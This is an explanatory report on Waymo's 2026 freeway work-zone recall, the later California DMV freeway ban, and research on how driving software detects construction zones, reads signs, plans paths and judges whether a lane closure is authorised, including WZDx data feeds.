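Waymo's description of the defect lists two causes, "failing to recognize the construction zone" and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", joined by "and/or". The report mentions only a failure of recognition for Phoenix. For the Bay Area, it gives both causes without specifying which applied to each of the seven cars.

Either cause leads to a missed change, but a car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception or advance information, while one that recognises the zone and enters it to get away from something else needs a different order of priorities.

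Waymo hasn't published how its software ranks hazards, but a simplified planner with invented numbers shows why better recognition can't fix the second fault. Suppose the planner scores each path by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by a penalty, then takes the path with the lower score. The penalty is 10 for entering a closed lane and 1,000 for hitting an object. The car is 90 percent sure the next lane is closed and estimates a 2 percent chance of hitting something if it stays where it is.

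- Moving into the coned-off lane costs 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Staying in the open lane costs 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

The car drives between the cones. If its recognition were perfect, the expected penalty for entering would rise from 9 to 10, and the car would still enter. To keep it out, the designers would have to raise the penalty for entering above 20, or above about 22 if the car were still only 90 percent sure.

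They can't simply make that penalty infinite, because moving into an empty closed lane may be the safest choice when a truck is about to hit the car. The word "inappropriately" in Waymo's description therefore matters a great deal. Moving over was defensible if a car was avoiding a likely collision, but not if it was moving away from a vehicle merging normally. The report doesn't identify the hazards, so an outsider can't tell which happened on May 18.

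The defect also meant that the cars might continue "at speed" after entering, which is arguably worse than the entry itself. A worker has time to get out of the way of a car that slows to a crawl, but a car at 65 mph covers 95 feet every second.

### What Waymo changed in June

The recall covered 3,871 copies of Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, the ones that can drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which is normal for a software fault because the copies behave alike. Waymo owns all the vehicles, so it installed the update itself and had no other owners to notify.

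The version of the report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA on June 17 described the remedy in one sentence. NHTSA (2026) noted in an acknowledgement letter that the remedy was still under development and that Waymo was restricting freeway driving in the meantime. Only that restriction was sure to work whichever cause was to blame, because it removed freeways from the ODD.

Waymo's amended report of July 2 lists six changes:

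| Change | Cause it addresses | What has to go right first |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway work zones | Failure to recognise the zone | The sensors pick up enough cues in time |
| Higher priority for work zones over other freeway hazards | Wrong ranking | The car recognises the zone |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a work zone | Neither, but it limits the harm from both | The car at least suspects a zone |
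| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a work zone | Neither, but it helps police and other responders stop or redirect the car | The car at least suspects a zone |
| Advance handling of planned work zones | Failure to recognise the zone | Waymo has an accurate schedule |
| More remote assistance for a car that enters a zone | Neither, but it may help the car get out | The car or a person notices the entry |

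Three of the changes do nothing unless the car detects at least some sign that it is in or near a work zone. A car that fails to detect a taper gives the closed lane no special priority, does not slow down for the work zone and does not use its improved response to emergency vehicles. Remote assistance may have the same weakness. The report doesn't explain how an assistant would learn that a car had entered a zone, and nothing would prompt a car that classifies its lane as open to request help.

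Handling planned closures in advance is the only measure that can work without the car's sensors. It suits the Phoenix events well, since the road agency had scheduled those zones. It offers less protection when a crew starts early, closes a different lane than scheduled, or responds to a crash.

The lower speed is the most useful addition for a car that is unsure, because the car needs only a suspicion to slow down. It also raises the risk of false alarms, such as slowing on an open freeway for a stray cone. Waymo did not publish how confident the car must be before it slows down, or how much it slows.

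### Did the cars return in June or in July?

According to the amended report, Waymo began installing the new software on June 16, began resuming freeway operations on June 25 and finished the update on June 29. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) dates the start of the return to July 29, with Phoenix first and Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon". Barmann, writing the next day, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days.

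The two dates probably describe different things. "Freeway operations" in the report need not include paying passengers, while Engadget was describing rides for the public, which customers could request by joining an interest list in Waymo's app. Waymo distinguished the two in November, when it suspended "commercial freeway rides" but continued freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. If so, the cars drove on freeways for 34 days, perhaps empty or with employees, before the public could ride again. Waymo has not publicly confirmed this.

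If the cars drove past many lane closures during those 34 days, Waymo had some evidence from real roads about the fix before it readmitted the public, but it had very little if it kept them away from construction. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying it was resuming service throughout its area, "including areas with construction". That could mean the earlier driving had left those areas out, or it could be meant only as reassurance.

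### US 101 and Interstate 280

On November 5, just over four months after the last car received the update, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, often so a crew can clear debris or work on the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

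A traffic break is an authorised rule change without cones or orange signs. The instruction comes from marked police vehicles, so its authority is easy to recognise, but understanding what the police are doing is harder. Software that treats a patrol car as just another slow vehicle may decide to overtake it. This is only one possible explanation, because the DMV has not published a cause. Waymo's June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a work zone, and the press accounts of the incident do not mention one.

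On November 11 the California DMV restricted Waymo's permits. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, so Waymo can't avoid it by running the same cars without passengers. The company suspended its commercial freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars continued to serve ordinary streets. The order became public only on November 17.

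The DMV found that the driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson said the reason was recurring entries into active zones where workers, vehicles and equipment are present (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 2026). The same spokesperson told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed to the order, and that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

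Before the cars return, Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Requiring both detection and response is a good choice because it covers both causes in the recall report, so Waymo could not satisfy the DMV just by showing that the cars label cones correctly.

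The DMV's public statements did not say whether the three cars near Burlingame failed to recognise the closure or gave priority to another hazard. The recurrence therefore shows that the remedy was insufficient, but not which part of it failed. It also doesn't show that Waymo skipped its checks, because an imperfect fix can easily pass a reasonable test. If the updated software wrongly entered one closure in every 1,000, it would still have about a 90 percent chance of passing 100 test closures without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

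A second recall followed. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), a November 28 article on a small technology site, reports that this recall covers 617 more vehicles than the first and came after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix at that point, and the cars were staying off the freeways. Hale's figure of 11 differs from both the 13 entries in the first recall and the three near Burlingame. If all 11 happened after the June update, the DMV did not cite at least eight of them when it explained its order.

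### No injuries and no collisions

Waymo replied that the November encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and notes that in earlier disputes it has cited its overall driverless record of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury.

None of the three entries ended in a collision, but three are too few to show that such entries are safe. If each entry has a chance *p* of ending in a collision, the chance that three independent entries all end without one is (1 − *p*)³. This stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 63 percent, so the three outcomes are compatible with a collision in more than half of all entries. Even if all 16 known entries from April, May and November had been free of collisions, the same calculation would allow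 a collision rate of up to about 17 percent. The uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest, because cars that enter the same closure on the same day are not independent trials.

The overall record is much stronger evidence, but it mostly covers other kinds of driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since. Work zones also make up so little of all driving that a serious weakness there may barely affect the average. Suppose they account for 2 percent of human drivers' serious crashes, about the same as their share of US road deaths, and that a driverless fleet has twice as many of those crashes per mile as human drivers do. The fleet could still have 95 percent fewer serious crashes overall if it avoided about 99 percent of the crashes everywhere else. So Waymo's cars may well be far safer than human drivers on the whole and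 still endanger road crews.

Waymo's "isolated" and the DMV's "recurring" could both be accurate, because Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars handled correctly. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update helped. If the cars met 10,000 closures before the May pause and 10,000 after the return, the fall from 13 entries to three would have cut the failure rate from 0.13 percent to 0.03 percent. But Waymo told customers in July that it might reroute cars for reasons it knew in advance, which could include construction. If rerouting reduced the closures met after the return to 1,000, three entries would mean a failure rate of 0.3 percent, more than double the old one.

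The case for the DMV's order does not depend on this rate, because crews were working in those lanes, the company had already had one chance to fix the fault, and staying off the freeways only makes passengers' trips slower. The rate matters more for deciding whether to let the cars back. The DMV's publicly described conditions do not include a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of closures that the cars must handle correctly, and the department has given no date for a decision.

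## Recognise a work zone and read what it requires

Waymo said some of its cars entered freeway work zones because they failed to recognise them, but recognition involves several tasks, and a car can do one well and still get the next wrong. Suppose a crew has closed the right lane of a freeway. The car has to detect the drums, signs and arrow board, read RIGHT LANE CLOSED, and see that the arrow points left. It then has to work out from these that the right lane ends at the taper and the left lane stays open, and plan a path that merges left in time.

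Most of the public evidence on how well machines recognise work zones and read what they require comes from one dataset, *ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Its core is 7,416 images from 18 US cities, of which 2,338 were photographed in Pittsburgh and 5,078 were picked from 45 million frames of road-inspection video. A later version added 2,234 images from other sources, including a commuter bus, for a total of 9,650.

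Annotators outlined 15 types of object, from cones and drums to workers and police officers. They also transcribed 360 different sign texts and labelled 62 kinds of sign graphics. Software reconstructed the human driver's path for 129,017 video frames.

### Detect the objects

Researchers usually score detection by average precision (AP). A detector outlines objects and gives each outline a confidence score. Precision is the share of its outlines that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it has found. Suppose an image contains three cones and the detector draws four outlines. From most to least confident, they are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The detector finds the first cone at a precision of 1/1, the second at 2/2 and the third at 3/4. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92, which researchers often write as 92.

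An outline counts as correct if it overlaps the real object enough. Overlap is the area the two shapes share, divided by the total area they cover. The ROADWork scores are averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A rectangular outline that sits a third of its width too far to the left has an overlap of 0.5, so it passes the lowest threshold and fails the other nine. An AP of 30 therefore doesn't mean that a detector misses 70 percent of the cones.

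Ghosh and colleagues first tried open-vocabulary models, which search an image for whatever object a user names. Two of them, OpenSeeD and Detic, scored 2.9 and 4.2. Older, simpler detectors did far better after training on ROADWork. Most recently, *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) added simulated work zones to the training images.

| Detector | Work-zone training | AP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | None | 2.9 |
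| Detic | None | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | ROADWork | 29.9 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork | 36.4 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork and extra video frames | 39.0 |
| Mask DINO, October 2026 | ROADWork and simulated images | 43.2 |

The two lowest scores are now mainly of historical interest. They show that those models had learned very little about work zones from general training on web images, not that the task is especially hard. They also aren't evidence about Waymo's cars, which have more sensors than the smartphones used to collect most of ROADWork and are trained on the company's own data.

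AP also doesn't reflect how much an error matters. Missing one drum in a taper of 13 hardly matters, but missing the only arrow board might. Distant objects, which appear small, are the hardest to detect. The October 2026 detector scored 21.0 on small objects and 47.5 on large ones. Scores also vary by location. Ghosh and colleagues found a gap of 7.4 points between cities, where barriers and panels can look quite different.

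### Read the signs and arrow boards

Even a detector that outlines a sign perfectly doesn't read the text on it. Ghosh and colleagues tested Glass, a program that finds and reads text in photographs, and it correctly read 56 percent of the words on work-zone signs. When they used a detector to find each sign and enlarged that part of the image threefold, accuracy rose to 60 percent. On signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, it rose from 13 to 32 percent.

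GPT-4o got 12 percent of the words right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 4.5 percent. Both models predate the current generation, so these scores are a poor guide to what a general model can read in late 2026.

The limit on small signs comes partly from optics. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view, roughly that of ROADWork's cameras, a four-foot sign spans 32 pixels at about 260 feet. A car at 65 mph covers that distance in 2.7 seconds. A longer lens gives the car more time, and the repeated signs before a freeway closure give it several chances to spot one.

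A car that reads a sign correctly must still work out whether the sign applies to it. Some signs in ROADWork are meant for pedestrians or delivery vehicles. Another is a notice that a Burger King is closed during construction, which matters only to a car going there.

ROADWork labels each arrow board as left, right, off or "none", where "none" means the lamps aren't visible. A detector trained on these labels has no separate class for the caution pattern or the double arrow. A single image can also show a flashing arrow while its lamps are dark, so the car has to watch the board for at least one full flash cycle.

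A worker can also change what a car may do while the rest of the zone stays the same. *Supplemental Material for ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows a worker who holds up STOP, then turns the paddle to SLOW as a truck passes, so the car may now go. The supplement also includes two failures that customers of a commercial self-driving service posted online. One car missed a DETOUR sign with a left arrow, and another missed an arrow board and kept its planned path when it should have moved right.

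### Combine the cues into one account

A car can detect and read everything in a work zone correctly and still get the road layout wrong. Suppose a crew places cones along both sides of an open lane. Some software groups nearby cones and draws a single outline around each group. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *WZPlanner* that this can join the two rows into one barrier across the road. The car then stops for a closure that doesn't exist, even though it found every cone.

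ROADWork tests this step by asking models to describe each scene, including where the work is and what it blocks. One score, SPICE, measures from 0 to 100 how well the objects, properties and relations in a description match those in a human's. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text, scored 9.9 before training on ROADWork and 42.7 after. Its descriptions became more relevant but also included objects that weren't in the scene. Giving the model a list of objects from a detector raised the score to 46.6, and giving it a list from the human annotators raised it to 49.9.

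The last figure suggests that better detection alone would not have helped much more. Two people describing the same scene would not score 100 either, so part of the remaining gap is not error.

A driving system would probably do better to record the state of each lane, where that state begins and the evidence for it than to describe the scene in prose. For example, it could record that the right lane is closed from the taper onward, based on 11 drums, one sign and one arrow board. If the arrow board turns out to belong to a truck that is only parked there, the system can withdraw that evidence and keep the rest.

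### Derive a path

ROADWork's path test compares a predicted path with the one the human driver took. After training, 75 percent of predicted paths were within half a degree of the driver's, or about 2.6 feet sideways at 300 feet. The predicted end point was within half a degree in 54 percent of cases, but in only 38 percent when the path curved sharply.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried a version whose vision component was trained on ordinary German city streets, without labels for work-zone objects. It still predicted 67 percent of paths to within half a degree. A model can evidently predict many paths by finding empty road or following the car ahead, and the researchers saw their own model do both. Such a model may not detect that a lane is closed, and it will go wrong when the car ahead takes a wrong path or when the empty road is the closed lane.

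Sahu and colleagues found a similar split in September 2026. Their model draws lane boundaries, work-zone boundaries and driving paths. They counted a curve as correct if it lay within half a metre of the true one, and scored the model by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. On real roads, the version with a camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) scored 0.99 for paths but only 0.55 for work-zone boundaries. Someone who checked only the paths would miss that the model often misplaced the edge of the closed area.

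The scores also fell sharply in unfamiliar places. The same version scored 0.97 for paths and 0.72 for work-zone boundaries in simulated towns from its training data, but only 0.40 and 0.16 in four new towns.

On 211 simulated routes, the model's driving score was 64.4 out of 100, compared with 59.3 for SimLingo, a general driving model about 40 times its size. It had 47 collisions to SimLingo's 71, but its success rate was slightly lower, at 34 percent against 37 percent, and neither model performed well enough for public roads.

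### WorkDrive: give a reason, then steer

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can often detect cones but still plan their path by the lane markings. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *WorkDrive* by training a model to connect what it detects to a driving decision.

To make the training examples, several vision programs list the objects in each ROADWork image, with their positions and rough distances. A larger model uses the list to write the driver's decision and its cause, for instance that the driver merges left because drums close the right lane. The researchers hide later video frames from the larger model when it identifies causes, so that it can't work backwards from what the driver did. This precaution is incomplete because the list still marks which objects lie along the driver's future path. An automatic check also discards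 weak explanations.

Jiang and colleagues then train Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on these examples. It learns to give a reason, choose one of five steering directions and draw a path of 15 points. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model when the path bends in the direction it chose. In use, the model gets only three camera frames and the car's recent path.

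The researchers tested it on 2,032 images from 110 video clips that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Average path error, in pixels | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B without work-zone training | 18.05 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2 without work-zone training | 16.09 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on paths only | 12.10 | 14.7% |
| With reasons | 11.87 | 12.3% |
| With reasons and a stated direction | 11.01 | 11.5% |
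| With the consistency reward as well | 10.68 | 7.0% |

Ordinary path training reduced the error most. Jiang and colleagues credit reasoning with a further 9 percent reduction, but the written reasons account for only about 2 percent, and the rest came when the model also had to state a direction. The drop in collisions is more impressive, because the rate fell by half after path training, and the consistency reward contributed more than half of that drop.

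By the end of training, the path matched the stated direction every time. That makes the model's behaviour easier to check, but the direction can still be wrong. A model that output "go straight" and drew a straight line into a closed lane would receive the full reward.

The output also leaves out waiting, which work zones often require. None of the five directions means "stop", and the points of a ROADWork path are evenly spaced, so they show where the driver went but not when. A model could match the path past a flagger perfectly and still drive it while the flagger's paddle showed STOP.

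### REACT-Drive: reuse the correction for an earlier failure

*Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first tested six models on ROADWork, counting a path as a failure if it was off by more than 50 pixels on average and more than 100 at the end. Each model failed on most of its paths in 70 to 82 percent of the scenarios. The researchers turned each failed scene into a diagram of objects and their relations to the car, grouped similar diagrams by computer, and sorted the groups by hand into eight patterns. These include dead ends, lane shifts, turns through a work zone, and overreaction to signs.

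REACT-Drive, the proposed remedy, stores corrections for such failures. For each failed case, a vision-language model fills in a short form stating whether to go around the work, on which side, and whether to return to the original lane afterwards. It then writes a small program that blocks off the forbidden part of the road and picks a destination. The system checks that the destination is on or near drivable road and close to where the human driver went. If the check fails, the model tries again, but after a set number of attempts the system stores the program even if it still fails.

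On the road, the system would look up the most similar stored case and run its program, which takes 0.58 seconds. A fine-tuned model took 17.9 seconds, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel a third of a mile.

| Method | Average error, in pixels | Error at the end of the path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | 208 | 384 | 11% |
| Same approach without the rules | 201 | 351 | 3% |
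| REACT-Drive | 55 | 102 | 4% |

The rules clearly bring the path closer to the human driver's, but they don't reduce collisions. Liao and colleagues attribute the best result to Qwen2.5-VL in one place and to GPT-4o in another, where Qwen2.5-VL has an average error of 86. REACT-Drive beats the alternatives whichever attribution is correct.

They also tested it on 100 photographs of 15 work zones outside ROADWork, where its average error was 64 pixels, compared with 128 for GPT-4o. The system did not drive a car in this test, although they describe it as a physical experiment.

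The most relevant test for unfamiliar changes left out one of the eight patterns, turning through a work zone. The error at the end of the path was 275 pixels with corrections for the other seven patterns, and 127 with corrections for all eight. Knowing more patterns helps with a new one, but much less than having corrections for it. When no stored case is similar enough, REACT-Drive uses an ordinary vision-language model, the component that failed in the first place. A safer design would treat the lack of a match as a warning and slow the car.

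The pixel errors of WorkDrive and REACT-Drive are not comparable. Both teams fine-tuned a Qwen model on ROADWork, but one reports an average error of 12 pixels and the other 208, so they must have set up the task very differently. Both also scored paths against recorded drives, where a bad decision cannot affect what the car encounters next.

### Use the map as a warning

A high-definition map stores the positions of a road's lane lines, kerbs and crossings to within centimetres. The car works out where it is on the map, predicts what its sensors should detect there, and compares this with what they actually detect. A solid line where the map has none, or traffic drums in the middle of a mapped lane, suggests something has changed.

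*RTMap* (2025) combines this comparison with positioning in one system and uses observations from many trips to update the stored map. *SceneEdited* (2025) is a city-scale benchmark for the same kind of updating. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliable detection of every local change as an open problem.

A mismatch may have causes other than road works, such as a permanent repainting of the road, an error in the map, or the car misjudging its own position. Suppose that one stretch of road in 100 has a temporary change, and that the comparison flags 90 percent of those stretches and 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 stretches it gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its warnings are correct.

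Suppose a second cue, a taper of cones, is 50 times as likely on a changed stretch as on an unchanged one. If the two cues err independently, seeing both raises the odds that the stretch has changed from 90:495 to 4,500:495, a probability of about 90 percent. A vehicle that has detected only a mismatch should therefore look for cones and signs before changing lanes.

Agreement with the map is also weak evidence that the road is unchanged. Crews on short jobs may leave the old lane lines in place, so a system that compares only lines will find no difference. Once a fleet has added the closure to its map, the map will still show the lane as closed after the crew leaves and the lane reopens.

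### Flag inputs unlike the training data

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the driving software and warns when the software may be in a situation it can't handle reliably. The simplest monitors check the software's confidence scores, but neural networks often produce high scores for images unlike their training data. Other monitors run several networks and issue a warning when their outputs conflict.

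Another common method measures how far an image is from the training data. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers, *z*. From the training images, the designers compute the average list, μ, and a table of how the numbers vary together, Σ. The monitor then calculates

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and warns if *d* exceeds a threshold. With a single number, *d* is just the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the training images average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image that gives 16 has a *d* of 3.

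The threshold is hard to choose. If the camera takes ten images a second and the monitor flags 1 percent of ordinary ones, there will be 360 false warnings an hour. Designers can require several flagged images in a row, but at 65 mph the vehicle travels 95 feet during each extra second of waiting.

A monitor of this kind measures how unfamiliar a scene looks. After the designers add thousands of work zones to the training data, a work zone no longer looks unfamiliar, so the monitor probably won't flag one. It can't detect whether the software has interpreted a particular zone correctly.

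### Strange scenes and changed rules

| | The rule has changed | The rule has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| The scene looks unusual | A taper closes the right lane | A truck loaded with cones is parked at the kerb |
| The scene looks ordinary | A temporary sign lowers the speed limit | A normal street |

Monitors and map comparisons help with the top row, where the agent still has to separate real changes from noise. About a fifth of ROADWork's images don't clearly show active work, and Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a cone in a parking lot. They define a work zone by its effect on the road network and the traffic rules, not by whether it contains orange objects.

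To search other image collections, however, they needed a rule based on things a computer could count. It accepts an image if it has at least three work-zone objects of at least two types, covering at least a tenth of the picture. In two other datasets, 85 and 77 percent of the images it picked were real work zones. That is useful for collecting data, but a car could not rely on it. The rule could accept a parked truck with cones and barricades on its bed, and it would miss a distant taper, which covers too little of the picture, or a lone service vehicle with flashing lights, which is only one object.

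The temporary speed limit is harder to recognise because nothing about it looks strange. The sign is white, like any other speed limit sign, and the road matches the map. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was similar, with police cars driving slowly on an open freeway. A system that detects unusual scenes may not flag such cases, so the car has to read every speed limit sign and check for people directing traffic, even on roads it has driven often.

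## Decide whether the change is authorised

A car that correctly reads RIGHT LANE CLOSED still doesn't know whether it has to leave the right lane. The sign could be a picture on the back of a truck, a prankster could have put it up, or a crew could have forgotten it on Friday. The car faces an authorised rule change only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

- Is the sign really there?
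- Did someone with authority put it there?
- Is it still in force?

Suppose a car estimates a 99 percent chance that the sign is there. If it is, there's a 98 percent chance that a road crew placed it, and if they did, an 85 percent chance that the closure is still in effect. The probability that the car must obey is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.85, or about 82 percent. Most of the doubt is about whether the closure has ended, so a better camera would hardly help, but a call to the road agency might settle it. Software that stored only the 82 percent would lose the separate estimates needed to work out which check would help.

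### Which evidence answers which question

| Evidence | Is the sign there? | Did someone with authority put it there? | Is it still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layout of signs, taper and arrow board | Strong, because a sensor error rarely produces the whole sequence | Fairly strong, because copying it takes equipment and effort | Weak, because an abandoned closure looks the same |
| Workers and work vehicles | Some help | Fairly strong, though anyone can buy a vest | Strong if they are present, weak if they are not |
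| Other drivers' behaviour | Some help | Weak, because drivers also avoid a prankster's cones | Some help if many drivers use the "closed" lane |
| Published closure | Little help | Strong if the place, time and lane match | Depends on how soon the agency records changes |
| Signed message | Little help | Strong evidence of who sent it | Depends on what the sender knew, and when |

A car can often answer the first question by watching for a few seconds. A sign painted on a truck moves with the truck, and a reflection usually appears in the camera image but not in the lidar data.

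Workers in a work zone are good evidence that the lane closure is still in effect, but an agent can infer little from their absence. A crew that has poured concrete may leave the site and keep the lane closed for days while the concrete hardens.

Counting other drivers overstates how informative their behaviour is. If ten cars in a row steer around some cones, nine of the drivers may just be following the car in front. A truck that enters the coned-off lane may belong to the crew, in which case its driver has permission that the driver behind lacks.

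### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should change the probability of a closure. It is simplest to use with odds:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a cue appears when a closure is in force than when there is no closure. If a car detects loose cones at 60 percent of real closures and 3 percent of open approaches, the ratio is 60/3 = 20.

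The numbers in this example are illustrative. One approach in 1,000 leads to a closure that is in force, so the odds of such a closure start at 1:999.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a closure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 1:999 | 0.1% |
| Stray cones | 20 | 20:999 | 2% |
| Full taper with an arrow board, in place of the stray cones | 5,000 | 5,000:999 | 83% |
| The same taper and a matching official listing | 5,000 × 50 | 250,000:999 | 99.6% |

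A ratio of 5,000 means, for example, that the car detects a full taper with an arrow board at half of all real closures and on one open approach in 10,000. This ratio replaces the one for stray cones because the taper is made of cones. The listing would have a ratio of 50 if agencies listed half of all real closures and also listed 1 percent of open approaches, where the work had finished early or the plan covered too much road.

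With these numbers, a car that treated every loose cone as a closure would be wrong about 49 times out of 50. But the starting odds of a closure should depend on the place and time. On a freeway at night, when crews do much of their work, one approach in 50 might lead to a closure. The probability of a closure given the same loose cones would then be 29 percent.

A missing listing is only weak evidence that the road is open. With these numbers, half of real closures have no listing, compared with 99 percent of open approaches, a ratio of about 0.5. A car that detects a full taper but finds no listing should lower its estimate that the closure is real from 83 to 72 percent, not conclude that the taper is fake.

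### Cues that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make another more likely when we already know whether a closure is in force. If a car finds three loose cones and multiplies 20 × 20 × 20, it gets a ratio of 8,000, which gives a probability of 89 percent, higher than for the full taper. But cones that fall off a truck tend to fall together, so the second and third add very little evidence of a closure.

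The step from 83 to 99.6 percent has the same weakness. A crew may finish early, leave the taper standing and forget to tell the road agency. The next car then encounters a full taper and a matching listing, both wrong for the same reason.

To avoid this error, the designers need to know how often a listing appears among approaches that already have a full taper. If it appears at 50 percent of the tapers in force and 25 percent of the abandoned ones, the ratio is 2 instead of 50. The odds become 10,000 to 999, a probability of 91 percent. A car that assumed independence would expect to be wrong in one such case out of 250 but would actually be wrong in one out of 11.

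This can easily happen with Colorado's list of work zones. In the Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025), the state explains that a running arrow board with a data connection keeps a work zone on the list for longer. If a crew leaves the board on after the work ends, a car may detect the arrow and then confirm it against a listing that is still there because of the same arrow.

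An operator can estimate the correct ratio from its own records. It would collect the full tapers its cars passed, find out which closures were in force, and count the listings among those that were and those that weren't. Until it has enough cases, it could treat everything that one crew sets up and reports as a single cue. Workers at the site are then especially useful evidence, because an abandoned taper doesn't have any.

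### The Work Zone Data Exchange

The official listing in the example could come from the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a common format in which American road agencies publish data on their work zones. An agency puts a data feed on the web, and map companies and fleet operators download it periodically. FHWA's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)* says the format is meant to help both ADSs and human drivers, and that without a common format, companies found it difficult and costly to use data from many agencies.

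AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's *Connected Work Zones Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00* (2024) sets out the successor to WZDx, which remains compatible with it. Its fields cover most of what a car needs to know:

| What the car needs to know | Fields in the standard |
|---|---|
| Which devices should be there | Type, position and status of each connected device |
| Who reported the zone | Data source and zone identifier |
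| Whether the zone is in force | Start and end times, active status, time of the data |
| What the zone requires | Location, open and closed lanes, tapers, speed limit |
| Who might be at risk | Presence and position of workers |

Since version 4.0, WZDx has also let agencies report how confident they are that workers are present. This is more useful than a plain yes or no because a car can combine the reported confidence with its own observations.

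The federal registry listed 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). U.S. DOT includes a Missouri county, a turnpike and the National Park Service among the publishers, so the feeds don't represent 40 states. Colorado, Massachusetts and Illinois have published feeds in the newer format.

Coverage also varies within a state. Much of the work in Colorado's feed is on two interstates, I-70 and I-25, so a missing listing is more informative there than on a city street where a utility crew has just arrived. Fitzpatrick (2025) found that Maine shared general updates about work zones with the navigation app Waze, but no real-time information about the work itself.

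*Maximizing Data Quality and Fitness for Purpose of Work Zone Data* (2025), a research proposal from the TRB Committee on RTSMO, a group of transport specialists, criticises the accuracy of work zone data. Agencies often enter annual plans that cover miles of road for months. Equipment suppliers frequently fail to switch off devices when the work ends, and some devices keep reporting from parking lots. Other entries lack the road name or the direction of travel. Map companies hesitate to use such data because they could be liable for misinforming drivers.

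The committee, which was asking for money to study the problem, described what goes wrong but gave no error rate. The Volpe Center now monitors feeds for errors and for entries that break the format, but a correctly formatted entry can still describe a closure that has already ended.

Caltrans told ITE that its feed updates one to two minutes after someone enters a change. The longer delay may come earlier, between when a crew moves the cones and when somebody reports it. Colorado relies mainly on contractors telling staff at a traffic centre, and it cannot detect in real time whether workers are present. Florida asks contractors to activate a closure in its system when they start and remove it when they finish, which should work well if they remember to do so.

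Caltrans receives about 50,000 closure requests a month after an initial screening. If all of those closures went ahead and crews forgot to report the end of 1 percent of them, California would gain about 17 outdated listings a day.

Unplanned events are the hardest to list in time. U.S. DOT (2020) summarises a comparison in three states in which Waze users reported freeway crashes on average three minutes before road agencies did. Only 40 percent of the Waze crash reports appeared in the agencies' logs. Some of the rest may have been mistaken, and the comparison didn't cover closures. A car can use crowd reports to anticipate trouble, but the users who send them have no authority to close a road.

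Sensors on the equipment can reduce the delay. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) recommends merging data on planned closures with data from connected devices. Colorado does this, but it has to use location and time to infer which work zone each device belongs to, which the state says adds uncertainty.

### Signed messages from the roadside

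A road agency can also send radio messages from a roadside unit directly to passing cars. The usual American security standard for these messages is IEEE 1609.2. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the message's exact content. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, which it gets from a certificate issued by an authority it already trusts. If even one character of the message has changed, the check fails. The certificate also limits what kinds of message the sender may sign, and for how long.

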